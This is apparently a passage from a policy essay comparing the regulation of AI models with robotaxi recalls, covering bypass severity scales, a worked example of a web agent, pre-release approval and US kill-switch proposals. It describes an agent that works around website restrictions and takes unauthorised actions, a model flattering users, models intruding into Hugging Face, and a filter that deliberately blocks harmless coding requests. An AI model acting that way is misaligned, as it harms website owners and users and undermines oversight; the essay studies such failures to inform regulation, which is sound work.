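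Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. NHTSA's grid rates car defects by severity and frequency. The proposed scale replaces frequency with the attacker's effort and opportunity, which makes sense when attackers cause the failures deliberately.

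A robotaxi also has an operational design domain, so California could order Waymo off freeways and leave the rest of its service running. A general-purpose model has no such boundary. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that such models make poor regulatory targets because their uses have no shared purpose, and that rules for them tend to be broad but shallow. A regulator could instead restrict one capability, as Anthropic's filters do for hacking. But such a restriction is harder to define than a freeway ban, because the same request to find a software weakness can come from someone repairing it or someone planning an attack. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and its new filter interrupts more ordinary coding work than the old one.

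Car regulators can usually see the harm and consult a traffic law. A model's harm may surface months later or on someone else's computers, as with the false police tip that took two months to detect. Often there is also no legal standard to apply. No law specified how much GPT-4o could flatter its users, for example. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. The contrast with cars is only partial, because traffic law doesn't settle how slowly a car should pass a school at drop-off time, and laws against computer intrusion already provide a standard for some of what agents do. Those laws usually require intent, however, which is hard to attribute to a model.

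Cruise's passengers could take a taxi after the suspension, and Anthropic's customers could still use the company's other models. But a business that had built its product around Fable 5 would have needed time to test a replacement. Good substitutes also weaken the safety case for a suspension, because attackers can switch as easily as customers. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that rival frontier models are no more than a few months behind and open ones less than a year, so a ban can at best delay the problem. A delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems.

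### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a hosted agent that runs errands on the web, such as booking travel and filling in forms. Each week the agent encounters 100,000 pages that restrict what it may do, for example by banning automated visitors. It bypasses the restriction on 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The company releases a patch and announces that the problem is fixed. The next week, its monitors find 20 more cases.

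If the monitors are as good as before, the patch has almost certainly helped, but the agent is still taking unauthorised actions. The table assumes a regulator with powers like those of California's DMV, but no AI law gives any US agency such powers.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides | Test for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Logs of each action, the user's request, the website and the model version | The company files; the regulator decides whether to investigate | The regulator can judge the cause and the failure rate, and the website owners know |
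| Recall, with a review of the remedy | Failures after the patch, with the number of restricted pages the agent met | The company declares a defect or the regulator orders it to; an independent tester examines the remedy | The new version meets a failure rate set in advance, on pages the tester chose |
| Restriction on one capability | Signs that the failures depend on that capability, here sending data to websites | The regulator, or the company by choice | The remedy passes review, then each stage of a gradual return |
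| Full suspension | Failures that continue under the restriction, a serious and imminent danger, or unreliable reports from the company | The regulator, with a prompt hearing before someone independent | The company explains the cause, the remedy passes, and outsiders can check the logs |

Under current rules, the company might not have to report these cases. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably wouldn't cover them, and the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already happened, which excludes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Under recall practice, the 20 cases would be treated as one defect with 20 occurrences. The company then couldn't present a pattern as a series of trivial events, and the regulator could calculate a rate.

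For the recall, suppose the regulator sets a limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to show that it meets the limit. It could run them on copies of websites within days, much faster than Waymo could find as many school buses. To keep the test varied and realistic, the tester should choose many of the pages and persuade some website owners to allow live trials. The company would also have to tell the affected owners, withdraw false forms where it can, and revise its own risk assessment. Some developers are poorly prepared to revise their assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework at 10% on whether new risks found after release feed back into its risk modelling.

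Meanwhile, the regulator could limit the agent to reading pages. It could still compare flights, but the user would have to press the button to book one. A program outside the model should enforce the limit, because the model's fault is that it works around restrictions. The company could later let the agent submit forms that the user has confirmed, then let it act alone on websites whose owners have agreed, and finally restore the full service.

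Full suspension would be excessive while the read-only limit works and the harm stays minor. If it became necessary, the company would need a short period to finish or cancel tasks, since cutting off thousands of agents at once could leave customers with a paid flight and no hotel. A robotaxi likewise has to reach a safe place before it shuts down. Somebody must also deal with what the agents leave behind. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes that organisations treat withdrawal as a formal process and name an officer responsible for the remaining risk.

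If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer would have no logs from other people's machines, so the report would have to come from a website owner or a hosting company. A recall could produce a corrected version for the tester to examine, but nobody could measure how many users had switched to it. Cloud companies could make their copies read-only or stop running the model, and the regulator could let them resume once the corrected version passed. People running their own copies could ignore all of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. Controls on outside platforms may still work after someone retrains the model, but none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

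### Is correction after release too late?

*Certified Safe* (2024) begins its case for approving frontier models before release with a drug disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people had died by the time inspectors tracked down what was left. The disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

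The proposal is modeled on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting the conditions for its use. This is stricter than California's permits because oversight would start before the product exists.

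The strongest reason for such a system is that AI regulators may not get the warnings that car regulators usually do. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times before its June recall without hurting anyone. If a model's first serious failure helps someone make a biological weapon, there may be no harmless cases to learn from. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms could be irreversible, and want policymakers to consider evidence from simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for autonomous AI. Regulators normally assume that a business understands and controls what it does, but much of that knowledge and control now belongs to the companies that supply its AI.

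Approval has serious weaknesses too. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators still need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them. A computing threshold may also miss dangerous models. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation while answering. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that even good tests can't cover tools and uses that appear later. Cruise had California's permission to operate when its car dragged a pedestrian, and nobody had foreseen that sequence of events.

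Requiring approval could also delay repairs. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing its instructions. With Fable 5, 18 days passed between the government's order and the lifting of the controls, including the time spent building the new filter. If every change had to wait that long, GPT-4o's users would have had the faulty version for more than three times as long as they did. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by letting developers make urgent repairs first and reviewing them afterwards, provided that the repairs add no new capability.

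### Who should be able to withdraw a model?

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the White House considered approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but met resistance from the industry and some of its own officials. The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, which would probably have needed a new law. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that Congress had not authorized.

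Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic, and it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get clearance. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but his complaint is hard to dismiss. The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

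Secret criteria make political misuse easier. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the June order raised questions about whether this feud had influenced it, which the administration's allies deny. The paper also casts doubt on whether the government has the expertise to judge models, since the federal cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff.

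California's DMV also has wide discretion, but it gave Cruise its reasons and a list of what to provide. Companies can also demand a prompt hearing. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter without details. An agency could give a developer the same protections while keeping the technical details of a dangerous bypass secret.

The June order also harmed safety, because Mythos 5's users were organisations finding and repairing weaknesses in their own software, and they lost the model for two weeks or more. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objects more broadly that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few hands and leave society less able to defend itself. Ball told the interviewer Wiblin in 2025 that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". A reactive approach suits faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which a developer can reverse within days,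 much better than a biological weapon.

Congress is considering several versions of a power to withdraw AI models. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Its sponsors cited the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

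Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026), a judge in Washington, D.C., could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Requiring a judge protects developers from a vindictive official, but the threshold is far above anything in car regulation, where Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after one crash that hurt nobody. The errand-running agent would fall far short of that threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.
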